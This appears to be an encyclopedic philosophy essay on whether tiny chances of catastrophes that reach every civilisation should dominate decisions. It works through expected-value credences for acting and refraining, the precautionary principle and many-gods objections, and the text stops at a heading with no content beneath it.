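# Whether existential risk should dominate decisions when unknown side effects could reach every civilisation

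## The question and the concepts it needs

An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of a civilisation's potential. Writers on the subject usually have humanity in mind, but a few imaginable accidents would harm every civilisation in the universe. Should even a minute chance of such an accident override everything else at stake in a decision? This is a question in ethics and decision theory (the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain).

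Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment that will bring a benefit of 10^6 units, where a unit might be one year of life in good health. Before the experiment starts, somebody asks whether it could have an effect that nobody has thought of, and whether that effect could destroy every civilisation, a loss of 10^30 units. She has no mechanism to point to, but her colleagues cannot rule the effect out, since nobody can test for something that nobody has described. Both numbers are illustrative, and all that matters is that the possible loss exceeds the benefit by an enormous factor, here 10^24. The experiment might also avert a catastrophe of the same size that would otherwise have happened.

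### Existential risk on Earth and beyond it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by their scope (how many people they threaten), their intensity (how badly each person would fare) and their probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, where "global" covers all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is either endurable or terminal, and a terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them permanently. An existential risk is both global and terminal, which means the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world tyranny that never ended could qualify without killing everyone, but a world war fought with conventional weapons does not, because humanity could recover from it.

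Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reviews the rival definitions and tightens this one. Extinction counts only if it is premature, because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does. It would not be a catastrophe if our descendants belonged to a different species, or lived equally good lives on other planets. Greaves also counts disasters short of extinction if they are at least about as bad as premature extinction. That benchmark picks out terrible events only if premature extinction is itself terrible, which, she notes, some ethical views deny.

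Bostrom uses "risk" in a subjective sense. Before the first atomic explosion, some people feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time had to decide with the knowledge they had. Whether the laboratory's experiment carries an existential risk likewise depends on what it is reasonable to believe beforehand, even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible.

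Both philosophers count only losses to Earth-originating life. Greaves considers a case in which Earth's life dies out while an unrelated alien civilisation carries on elsewhere. She counts this as an existential catastrophe because she is interested in the absolute amount of value lost, not its share of a cosmic total. For a similar reason, she excludes from "the value of the future of humanity" anything that does not depend on humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens who never have contact with us. These choices are sensible for discussing risks to humanity, but in the experiment they have the odd result that an accident destroying every civilisation except ours, and leaving our own prospects unchanged, would not count as an existential catastrophe. The definition at the head of this section therefore covers the potential of any civilisation, and the total loss is the sum over all the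 civilisations that the accident harms.

With that extension, the loss grows with the number of civilisations destroyed. If each civilisation's future were worth 10^27 units, losing a thousand of them would add up to the 10^30 units in the example. When only one civilisation dies out, another may eventually settle the planets it would have used and so make up for part of the loss, but after an accident that reaches all of them, there may be nobody left to do this.

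### Three readings of "all possible civilisations"

The phrase "all possible civilisations" can refer to three very different sets, and the size of the supposed loss depends on which one the speaker means.

"Every civilisation" may mean every civilisation that effects from Earth can reach. Nothing travels faster than light, and the expansion of space is accelerating, so effects that start on Earth today will never get beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and proposes the name "affectable universe" for the sphere inside it. The observable universe extends much further, to 46.4 billion light years, because the oldest light now arriving left its sources when they were far closer to us. The ratio of the two volumes is (16.5/46.4)^3, or about 0.045, which fits Ord's statement that we could ever affect less than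 5% of the galaxies we can now observe. That share is shrinking. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, which Ord describes as well supported but not settled. If the expansion were not accelerating, the limits would need to be recalculated.

Or the phrase may mean all the civilisations that exist anywhere, including those beyond the range of any signal, which could be a vastly larger set. Ord reports that cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue much the same outside the regions he describes, and that the whole universe may be infinite. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* allows for one exception, a "small universe" in which we can already see everything there is, including our own galaxy at earlier times. Otherwise, most matter is out of sight. If Ord's limits are right, no accident in a laboratory on Earth could harm a civilisation outside the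 affectable universe. Even if our recklessness were evidence that similar civilisations are reckless too, their experiments would cause the distant harm, not ours.

The widest reading includes civilisations that could exist but may not. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, a survey of how aliens could bear on catastrophic risk, lists humanity as a possible threat to the emergence of future alien intelligence. Suppose the experiment sterilised a planet on which intelligent life would have evolved a billion years from now. No member of that civilisation would ever exist to suffer the harm. Whether the universe would still be worse off is a question for population ethics, which deals with how many people there should be and who they should be. On the totalist view, as Greaves explains it, the goodness of a world with respect to welfare is the sum of the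 lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so the absence of a civilisation with good lives is a loss. She finds it less clear what follows on a "person-affecting" approach, which roughly ties the badness of an outcome to its being bad for someone. Both views can leave out civilisations that would never have arisen whatever anyone did, because no choice affects them.

The useful concept for a decision is reach, the set of civilisations that an action could affect. In the example, the 10^30 units represent a loss within the experiment's reach, including that of civilisations that would have arisen there later. Someone with a person-affecting view may want to use a smaller number.

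### Four kinds of not knowing

The person who raises the alarm in the laboratory does not know whether the experiment is dangerous. This uncertainty could be of several kinds, and the methods for dealing with one kind may be useless for another.

In the easiest condition, the decision-maker knows the probabilities. A roulette player cannot tell where the ball will land, but she knows the number of pockets and can work out the odds of every bet.

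In most decisions, unlike in roulette, the probabilities are uncertain even when the possible outcomes are clear. Someone who buys a used car knows that the gearbox may fail within a year, but has to guess how likely that is from the mileage, the seller's manner and a cousin's bad experience with the same model. Many people find this uncertainty more unpleasant than a gamble at known odds. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014), a review of how economists model ignorance, describes attempts to accommodate this "uncertainty aversion", which Daniel Ellsberg reported in 1961.

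Under deep uncertainty, we lack good grounds for choosing any single set of probabilities, or lack good grounds for treating any list of outcomes as complete. The DMDU Society, an association of people who work on decisions under deep uncertainty, describes it as a situation in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model that connects actions to consequences, the probabilities to feed into it, which consequences to consider, and how much each of them matters. A couple deciding whether to sell their house on a low coast may be in this position. The specialists they consult have different models of the sea level fifty years from now, no one can tell them what flood defences future governments will build, and the couple disagree with each other about what living by the water is worth.

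Unawareness is a different failing, in which a person has not thought of some outcome at all and so never considers how likely it is. In their book *Beyond Uncertainty*, Katie Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone who chooses a career by comparing pay, hours, prestige and social benefit, and overlooks its effects on health. They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision there and then, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This makes unawareness a deliberately broad category. It includes a moment's absent-mindedness and also the position of the early industrialists, who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect and could not have allowed for one however hard they thought.

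Their main example shows how unawareness distorts a decision that looks complete. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or keep uprooting the plants by hand. She draws up a table with two states of the world (the moth eats the cactus, or it does not), fills in the outcome of each option in each state, and compares the options. Her table has no column for the moth becoming a pest itself and eating native plants. Better probability estimates would not help her, because they would cover only the states she has listed. She may also have missed options, such as a targeted chemical, and the laboratory may have missed some too if it considers only running the experiment or abandoning it. The moth that Australians released in the 1920s did control the prickly pear, but some of the country's other imported pest controls turned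 out badly.

Unawareness and deep uncertainty overlap, since unknown gaps in a list of possible outcomes are one reason why nobody can defend a full set of probabilities. But either can occur without the other. The couple on the coast may have thought of everything that could happen to the house and still face deep uncertainty. The career-chooser overlooked her health, but a talk with a friend might be enough to remind her.

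The person who raises the alarm about the experiment cannot name the effect she fears, but she knows that her list of possible effects may have gaps. The central puzzle of Steele and Stefánsson's book is that people learn to recognise situations in which surprises are likely, even though nobody can predict which new possibility will occur to them. They mention storing captured carbon dioxide underground as a technology new and radical enough, judging by the history of innovation, to have consequences that no one has thought of. Bostrom includes an entry for something unforeseen in each of his four classes of existential catastrophe. In physics experiments, too, he worries most about dangers that nobody has listed. Physicists have described a few possible disasters, such as vacuum decay (a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light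 and destroy what it met), but they keep discovering strange phenomena, and some still undiscovered may be more realistic ways for an experiment to go wrong.

### Expected value, and the two credences

The standard tool for comparing risky options is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A £1 raffle ticket with a 1 in 200 chance of winning £100 has an expected value of £100/200 − £1, a loss of 50 pence.

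For the experiment the calculation needs two credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Let q be the credence that running the experiment causes the catastrophe, and let r be the credence that refraining leaves in place a catastrophe the experiment would have averted. Catastrophes that would happen either way cancel out of the comparison. That leaves two lines:

Run: 10^6 − q × 10^30

Refrain: −r × 10^30

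Running the experiment has the higher expected value whenever q is less than r + 10^−24. Suppose q is 3 × 10^−24 and r is 1 × 10^−24. Running then has an expected value of −2 million units and refraining has −1 million, so refraining is better. If r rises to 2.5 × 10^−24, the expected value of refraining drops to −2.5 million and running becomes better. The choice therefore depends on the difference between two credences that are too small for any experiment to measure.

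We include r because declining to run a laboratory trial could also lead to catastrophe, strange as that may seem. Greaves gives the example of helping somebody across the road, which may, by changing which people are later born, lead to a permanent tyranny a century afterwards. No one could foresee this, and it is equally possible that not helping leads there. If we define an existential catastrophe by the value actually lost, then helping was itself one, which she finds a little odd though perhaps harmless. Defining it by the loss of expected value avoids the oddity, because expected value depends on what the evidence supported beforehand. She also discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad, such as an experiment that unexpectedly saved every civilisation within its reach.

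### The three positions and where they part

Those who accept the caution argument hold that a tiny chance of harm to all civilisations outweighs any ordinary benefit of acting. This extends Bostrom's rule of prioritising existential risk to unknown effects on everyone. They would stop the experiment unless somebody could show that q is negligible even when multiplied by 10^30.

Defenders of the symmetry reply say that unknown effects may be good as well as bad, and may follow from refraining as well as from acting. Without evidence that these effects lean one way, they treat q and r as equal, and so favour the experiment for its ordinary benefit of 10^6 units.

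People who favour precaution with a limit would support study, delay or safeguards when there is a specific reason to suspect danger, but they would cap the resources and benefits given up to study or avoid a risk. A worry with no mechanism or evidence behind it might justify briefly reviewing an experiment, but not stopping it.

The disagreement between them comes down to four points:

- Whether anything a civilisation does could reach all the others. If nothing could, the figure of 10^30 is too high for the experiment or for any other action.
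- Whether acting is more dangerous than refraining, so that q is greater than r even for effects nobody has thought of.
- Whether tiny chances of unlimited harm should count in full. Critics use the word fanaticism for the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough value can always outweigh a certain modest good.
- How to choose when nobody can defend any particular values for q and r, in which case the two lines above cannot be filled in.

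## The case for extreme caution

The caution argument needs five premises to show that the laboratory should stop its experiment. The writers who come closest to making this argument each defend only some of those premises.

1. A civilisation's future can hold so much value that protecting it takes priority over every ordinary aim. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued this for humanity.
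2. An accident that destroyed every civilisation within reach would cost the sum of their futures. This extends Bostrom's premise, and he does not take the step himself.
3. Nobody can show that an untried action is safe enough for an ordinary benefit to justify the gamble. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply the reasoning, although they apply it to dangers that physicists have already described.
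4. A possible loss counts in full proportion to its probability, however small that is. Bostrom's calculation assumes this, and critics of fanaticism deny it.
5. Refraining carries no matching risk, so r is zero. None of these authors argues for this, and Ord and colleagues reject it for acts that have no plausible way of destroying the world.

### From one civilisation to all of them

Bostrom began by estimating how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. The region has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and each second of delay would mean losing more than 10^13 potential lives. If future people could exist as simulations on computers powered by stars, the loss would rise to about 10^29 potential lives a second.

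Bostrom takes these numbers as a reason for caution rather than haste, because a delay loses only some years of a very long future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million, so he reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who wants the greatest expected total of welfare should therefore make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he turned this into a rule of thumb for anyone pursuing the impartial good. The rule, which he calls Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

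Bostrom compares settling space sooner with settling it later. This comparison gives the laboratory a strong reason to postpone the experiment while somebody studies it, but not to permanently abandon a technology that a civilisation may need. One of the failures Bostrom wants to prevent is a civilisation never realising its potential.

The argument also assumes that welfare adds up across people and counts the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom thinks both conditions can be relaxed somewhat without changing the result, and he sets aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people. On a person-affecting view, the stakes may be far lower. He estimates that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, which would make it very important but not dominant, in the same range as poverty and disease. He adds that if people alive today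 have even a 1% chance of living to enjoy the settlement of space, their own stakes could be astronomical too, though they would then want settlement to come quickly as well as safely.

Bostrom mentions other civilisations only in a footnote to this calculation, where he says they may have colonised parts of a larger region before we arrive. Ord and colleagues discuss vacuum decay, which could reach other civilisations, but when they calculate the harm from a physics disaster, they use the destruction of the Earth.

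Suppose the extension is right and, for now, that r is zero. Refraining is then better whenever the expected loss, q × 10^30, exceeds the benefit of 10^6, which is true for any q above 10^−24. If q is 10^−20, for example, the expected loss is 10^10 units, ten thousand times the benefit.

The threshold depends on whose losses count. Taking a unit as one year of life in good health, and using Bostrom's figures for people already alive, the same experiment gives four answers:

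| What the catastrophe destroys | Loss in units | Refraining is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining years of six billion living people | 2.4 × 10^11 | about 4 × 10^−6 |
| The same, for a thousand civilisations of that size | 2.4 × 10^14 | about 4 × 10^−9 |
| Humanity's whole future | 10^27 | 10^−21 |
| The whole futures of a thousand civilisations | 10^30 | 10^−24 |

For somebody who counts whole futures, raising the number of civilisations at risk from one to a thousand makes little difference to this decision, because no one can measure a probability of 10^−21 either. The number matters much more when the benefit is large. If the experiment would lower humanity's own risk of extinction by one percentage point, the gain would be 10^25 units. That would justify the experiment as long as q stayed below 1 in 100 and only humanity were in danger, but with a thousand civilisations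 at stake, q would have to stay below 1 in 100,000. The caution argument can therefore rule out an action that Maxipok, applied to humanity alone, would require.

### Why q cannot easily be pushed below the threshold

A probability of 10^−24 is about the chance of picking out one marked molecule at random from two tablespoons of water. Scientists sometimes give smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about the risk from physics experiments, mentioned probabilities of less than 10^−40. At face value, that is more than sixteen orders of magnitude below the threshold. But the figure is much less likely to be right than it looks, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is far larger than 10^−40.

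Ord and colleagues put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety analysis is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

An analyst who calculates the risk supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the analysis is sound adds just under 10^−9 to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10^−3 × 10^−3, or 10^−6. The overall risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the analyst's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

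For the laboratory, the gap could be far wider. If P(X|A) is 10^−40, the chance of a flaw is still one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is as low as one in a billion, then q is still 10^−12. The expected loss is then 10^18 units, a trillion times the benefit, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed. To bring q down to 10^−24, someone would have to justify a probability of 10^−21 for catastrophe given a flaw, without relying on the flawed analysis.

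Retraction rates offer a rough check on the guess that an analysis has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues treat the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was 6.3 × 10^−5, but the researchers who measured it estimated that it would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may have fewer flawed papers than biomedicine, but a long argument has many steps that could be wrong. If an analysis has thirty steps and each has a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

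Ord and colleagues separate errors of calculation from errors in the model of a particular situation and errors in the background theory. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. They made this mistake even though they had the right theory and knew that the stakes were high. Lord Kelvin's error was in the background theory. He calculated from the way the Earth loses heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactivity generates heat inside the planet. His error is close to what the person in the laboratory fears, since no amount of checking could have revealed a process that nobody had thought of.

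When an analysis's estimate of the risk, P(X|A), is already minute, almost any value of P(X|not A) will be higher, so doubt about the analysis raises the estimate. If the estimate were middling, doubt could just as well lower it. Some tiny probabilities can be known. Lottery operators rely on odds of less than one in a million because they know how the draw works and can count the tickets, but no one can count the ways in which a new experiment might go wrong.

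A second, independent argument for safety can protect against a flaw in the first, and Ord and colleagues praise a collider safety study that relied on several such arguments. If each argument had a one in ten thousand chance of failing, two would both fail with a probability of 10^−8, and it would take six to reach 10^−24. Finding six arguments that share no theory, data or habits of thought would be very hard, and the estimate of their independence could be wrong.

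This shows only that the laboratory cannot certify q as lower than 10^−24, not that q is higher. The result depends on P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest term to estimate, and their examples concern disasters for which someone has proposed a mechanism. When no one has proposed a mechanism, as with the fear that dropping a pencil might end the world, they think *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two expected losses are equal. A defender of the caution argument has to explain why the experiment differs from the pencil. The obvious difference is its novelty, but Ord and colleagues' formula does not determine how much novelty should raise the estimate.

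### Ruin and the low bar

Someone could defend extreme caution without estimating q. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish ordinary harm from ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, can't keep betting to win it back. They argue that people should not take an action with a suspected risk of ruin for society or for life on Earth without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and that the burden of proof falls on those who want to take it.

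Taleb and colleagues base part of their case on repetition. If an action carries a probability p of ruin and people repeat it n times, the chance of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − p)^n, assuming the trials are independent. With p at one in ten thousand, the chance is about 63% after 10,000 trials and over 99% after 50,000. Each trial looks reasonable by itself, and whatever justifies the first seems to justify the next. Taleb and colleagues would therefore treat any genuine risk of ruin as though it were inevitable.

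This is a serious point about policies, and the laboratory should ask how many similar experiments others will run. But "inevitable" holds only in the long run, which may be extraordinarily long. At a probability of 10^−20 per experiment, a million experiments carry a combined risk of about 10^−14. The total can also stay small for ever if people learn to make each experiment safer than the last. If the risk halves every time, the total never exceeds twice the risk of the first experiment.

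Their other argument is that permanent destruction is infinitely bad. They measure harm by its extent over the whole time it lasts, so a permanent loss is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and no finite benefit can balance it. Cost-benefit analysis then cannot help. This would make the 10^−24 threshold irrelevant, because any q above zero would settle the matter.

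It is hard to accept that an existential catastrophe would be an infinite loss. If the universe will eventually become unable to support life, the future that a catastrophe destroys is finite, however long. And if the loss were infinite, any chance of catastrophe under both options would make both expected losses infinite, with no way to compare them. The argument for caution would then work only if the cautious option carried no risk of catastrophe, rather than just a smaller risk than the alternative. A better version of the argument is that ruin removes every later opportunity to recover or learn, which is a reason to treat it as worse than a series of smaller losses with the same total.

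Taleb and colleagues would apply their precautionary principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system, and they think analysts can often tell whether harm could spread without knowing exactly what it would be. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can multiply and cross with wild plants, but would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management because its accidents stay local. They also treat some risks as practically zero, since the Earth has come through trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Someone applying their reasoning to a laboratory experiment would ask whether it does anything that nature has not already done many times, and whether its effects could spread. Their argument gives little support to a vague fear that offers no reason to answer yes to either question.

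In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) defends the more modest principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He observes that institutions already set their standards of proof by how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, to avoid sending home someone who is. Criminal courts err in the other direction, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

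Price, writing about the risk that artificial intelligence poses to humanity, uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to a species. That limit is still some seventeen orders of magnitude above the caution argument's threshold of 10^−24. To get from his principle to that threshold, one must also assume that the acceptable probability falls in strict proportion to the damage without ever levelling off, which he does not claim.

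Price is mostly concerned with which dangers deserve attention. The laboratory could take a danger seriously by commissioning a study, calling in outside critics or waiting a year, without giving up the experiment. Price considers the worry that his principle would prohibit nearly everything if someone described a large enough disaster. He calls this "a reasonable point" and answers that any practical response will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. The engineers who warned against launching the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, for example, had designed the part they expected to fail in the cold. The person who raises the alarm in the laboratory may be an excellent physicist, but her expertise is little help in judging an effect she cannot describe.

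### Whether existential risk has serious rivals

Someone can accept that the future is immensely valuable and still deny that existential risk should dominate decisions about it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, makes this argument against Maxipok. Its central example is a world in which terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also entrench authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

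If the future without that government is worth V if we survive, then staying as we are has an expected value of 0.99V and forming the government has an expected value of 0.95V. The lower risk of extinction adds 0.01V, but the damage to the surviving future subtracts 0.05V. Maxipok still favours the government because it ranks options only by their chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Maxipok would be safe if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, since we could then improve the future only by making the good group more likely. Bostrom has suggested that the concept of existential risk is most useful when futures divide roughly like this, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best course. Forethought doubts that futures divide this way. A dictator with permanent power could understand what is good and not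 care. Groups with different values could also divide up space, and the future's total value would then depend on how much each of them controlled. Perhaps goodness has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach, but if badness has no such limit, futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

Forethought thinks these differences could last, because an advanced AI system might enforce a constitution indefinitely, and star systems may be so easy to defend that the first division of territory becomes permanent. If the differences instead faded over millions of years, extinction would be the only event that mattered. Forethought considers a lasting entrenchment of some kind this century at least as likely as extinction. It does not deny that reducing existential risk is important, but proposes also prioritising other events if the decisions around them could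 change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

The objection is to the first premise of the caution argument, that protecting a civilisation's future from catastrophe takes priority over other aims. A defender can answer that the premise applies only to *ordinary* aims. A benefit of 10^6 units is ordinary, so the laboratory's choice is the same whether or not Forethought is right about constitutions and territory.

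The defender can also appeal to scale. A lasting 5% improvement in humanity's future would be worth 5 × 10^25 units in the example, but the loss of a thousand civilisations would be 20,000 times as large. This answer works only if the improvement affects humanity alone. If a spreading human civilisation meets others, whether it conquers them or coexists with them may change their futures too, and a 5% loss to all thousand would be as bad as a 5% chance of destroying them. The defender would do better to drop the claim that catastrophe always comes first and claim only that large enough stakes outweigh ordinary benefits, which is enough for the caution argument.

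Forethought's example raises another difficulty with turning caution into a general policy. Cancelling one trial loses 10^6 units, but preventing every laboratory in the world from ever running a similar one might require an authority like the example's world government. If that authority made humanity's future 5% less valuable, it would be worth having only if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe for all thousand civilisations by more than 1 in 20,000.

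## The reply that unknown effects cut both ways

The threshold of 10^−24 for q depended on setting r to zero, as if nobody could come to harm because the laboratory cancelled its experiment. Defenders of the symmetry reply put r back. Subtracting the expected value of refraining from the expected value of running gives the gain from running the experiment:

(10^6 − q × 10^30) − (−r × 10^30) = 10^6 − (q − r) × 10^30

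Only the difference q − r matters, however large q is. Suppose q is 10^−12, the figure that came from doubts about the safety analysis, and r is also 10^−12. Running the experiment and not running it then each carry an expected loss of 10^18 units, so running it is better by its ordinary benefit of 10^6 units. The doubts that keep q from being lower also apply to r, because nobody can rule out a catastrophe that the experiment would have averted.

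Adding civilisations multiplies the possible harm from running and from refraining by the same factor, so it does not save the argument for caution. With N civilisations at stake, each with a future worth 10^27 units, the gain is 10^6 − (q − r) × N × 10^27. If q equals r, N has no effect, and if r is larger, each extra civilisation strengthens the case for going ahead.

A similar dispute exists over the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The philosopher David Pearce infers that people should drive "ultracautiously", so that they injure somebody in as few branches as possible. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, replies that a driver who cares about suffering should try to reduce the total expected suffering across all branches. Extreme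 caution may increase that total, for instance by making people less effective at preventing suffering elsewhere. He adds that a small probability of a terrible outcome is equally worth avoiding whether there is one world or many, provided the expected outcomes are equivalent.

Only part of this applies to the laboratory case. Extra branches multiply everything, including ordinary benefits like getting to work on time, so they don't change the ranking of the options. Extra civilisations, however, multiply the two catastrophe terms but not the benefit of 10^6. If q and r differ at all, then with enough civilisations that difference will decide which option ranks higher.

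### Three versions with different advice

"Unknown effects cut both ways" can mean at least three things. On the cancellation version, good and bad unknown effects are equally likely and equally large, so q equals r. On the incomparability version, nobody can compare q with r, so unknown effects give no guidance. The risky-caution version is only that refraining also has unknown effects, so r is above zero.

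A second, hypothetical experiment shows how much these differ. It has the same unknown effects, but an ordinary loss of 10^6 units instead of the benefit.

| Version | Claim about q and r | Experiment with a benefit of 10^6 | Experiment with a cost of 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | They are equal | Run it | Refrain |
| Incomparability | Nobody can say which is larger | No verdict | No verdict |
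| Risky caution | r is above zero | Estimate the difference first | Estimate the difference first |

Only the cancellation version of the reply lets the ordinary effects settle the matter. If the laboratory cannot compare two possible losses of 10^30 units, adding a million units to one side does not make them comparable. Getting from "no guidance" to "run the experiment" requires a further rule that people may leave out of the calculation whatever they cannot compare. The post *consequentialism and cluelessness* comes close to such a rule. It estimates the value of an act at one life saved and finds no compelling reason to revise the estimate because of utterly baseless speculation about distant effects. This is sensible for ordinary acts, but whether it is sensible for a new kind of physics experiment depends on whether speculation about the experiment's effects is equally baseless.

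The risky-caution version is the hardest to deny, but it supports the weakest conclusion. It removes the caution argument's fifth premise, that refraining carries no matching risk. It does not show that anyone should run the experiment, because r can be above zero and still be smaller than q.

### From Pascal's gods to the precautionary principle

The reply is much older than the worry about laboratories. Pascal argued that believing in God is prudent because even a small chance of an eternal reward or punishment outweighs anything one could lose by believing. His critics answer with the many-gods objection. For all anyone knows, there is a god who rewards people for believing what the evidence supports and severely punishes those who believe in order to avoid future harm. The wager then gives as strong a reason not to believe as to believe.

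Neil Manson applied this objection to environmental policy in 2002. Turner and Hartzell explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that he found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a kind of damage, a state of knowledge about what might cause it, and a remedy. If the damage is "catastrophic" and the state of knowledge is "merely possible", the result is what he calls the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy for any activity that could conceivably end in catastrophe. Manson objects that the remedy could conceivably end in catastrophe too. The principle therefore gives the same reason for banning an activity and for not banning it.

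*Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay, quotes his general lesson that a possible catastrophe cannot compel anyone to adopt a remedy "unless we also know" that the remedy has no catastrophic results. Taken literally, this standard is too high, because nobody can know this about any remedy, and people would be excused from acting even on a well-documented danger. The objection works better as a demand for consistency. If the mere possibility of catastrophe counts against the experiment, it must also count against cancelling it.

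A defender of caution can respond by requiring more than mere possibility, such as some preliminary evidence that the activity does harm. Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence a precautionary principle requires before it applies, the less useful it is where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it. The problem is worse for the laboratory. Any such requirement would exclude a worry about an effect that nobody has described, because the worry comes with no evidence about that particular effect.

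Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, makes a related objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that every course of action carries some such risk, including regulating, so these versions forbid both regulating and not regulating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms from action and inaction are typically unequal. With asbestos, for instance, regulators disregarded early warnings of lung disease for lack of proof, and by the time they had proof it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

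Limiting the principle to severe dangers does not help in the laboratory's case, because the imagined dangers on both sides are as severe as possible. The answer about balance is better, but the asbestos case involved a named substance and a suspected disease. It does not show whether harms are also unbalanced when nobody can name them, which would need separate evidence.

Sunstein's objection also has a narrower target than the caution argument. It applies to a rule that forbids every option that might cause a catastrophe, because such a rule leaves no options. Someone who maximises expected value can still choose the option with the smaller expected loss once q and r have values, but she can no longer assume that this will mean refraining.

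### Häggström and Munthe on who faces many gods

The Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe suggested in blog posts that the case for worrying about existential risk is like Pascal's wager. If the many-gods objection defeats Pascal, it may therefore defeat that case too. On this view, anyone who thinks the possible end of humanity justifies almost unlimited effort must explain either where the effort should stop or why she does not attend mass to insure herself against hell. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) reports and answers a reply by Olle Häggström, who writes about existential risk.

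Häggström used the many-gods objection to distinguish Pascal's wager from arguments about existential risk. Religions disagree about how to escape damnation, so the wager does not favour any particular course of action, whereas arguments about existential risk supposedly do. Munthe answers that the objection applies equally to those arguments. People can imagine a great many ways in which nature or human action might bring about the ultimate harm, so the argument alone does not support much specific action. If it instead supports spending everything on the first such danger that comes to mind, its defenders have as much reason to enter the first church they pass and stay there praying.

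Munthe is too quick to treat many dangers like many gods. Rival gods make conflicting demands, so worshipping one may offend another. But watching for asteroids does not, as far as anyone can tell, make an epidemic more likely, and efforts to prevent asteroid strikes and engineered diseases mostly just compete for the same budget. Munthe anticipates this objection and argues that each danger would justify spending the whole budget, leaving nothing for the others. However, someone comparing expected values would spend each pound where it reduces the risk most, and could divide the budget between the dangers.

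His answer is much stronger against a danger that nobody can describe. Cancelling the experiment might prevent one unknown catastrophe but allow another that the experiment would have averted, just as satisfying one god might offend another.

Häggström also argued that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for particular religious teachings. Munthe replies that this merely assumes an arbitrary threshold below which a probability may be ignored. He adds that ignoring dangers because they are uncertain goes against the main reason for taking existential risk seriously, the size of the harm. A defender of the symmetry reply can say that evidence matters because it breaks the tie between q and r, since a danger with evidence on only one side has no equally credible opposite. She can therefore distinguish an asteroid on a measured course from an angry god without setting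 a threshold. Her view also means that very weak evidence may break the tie.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

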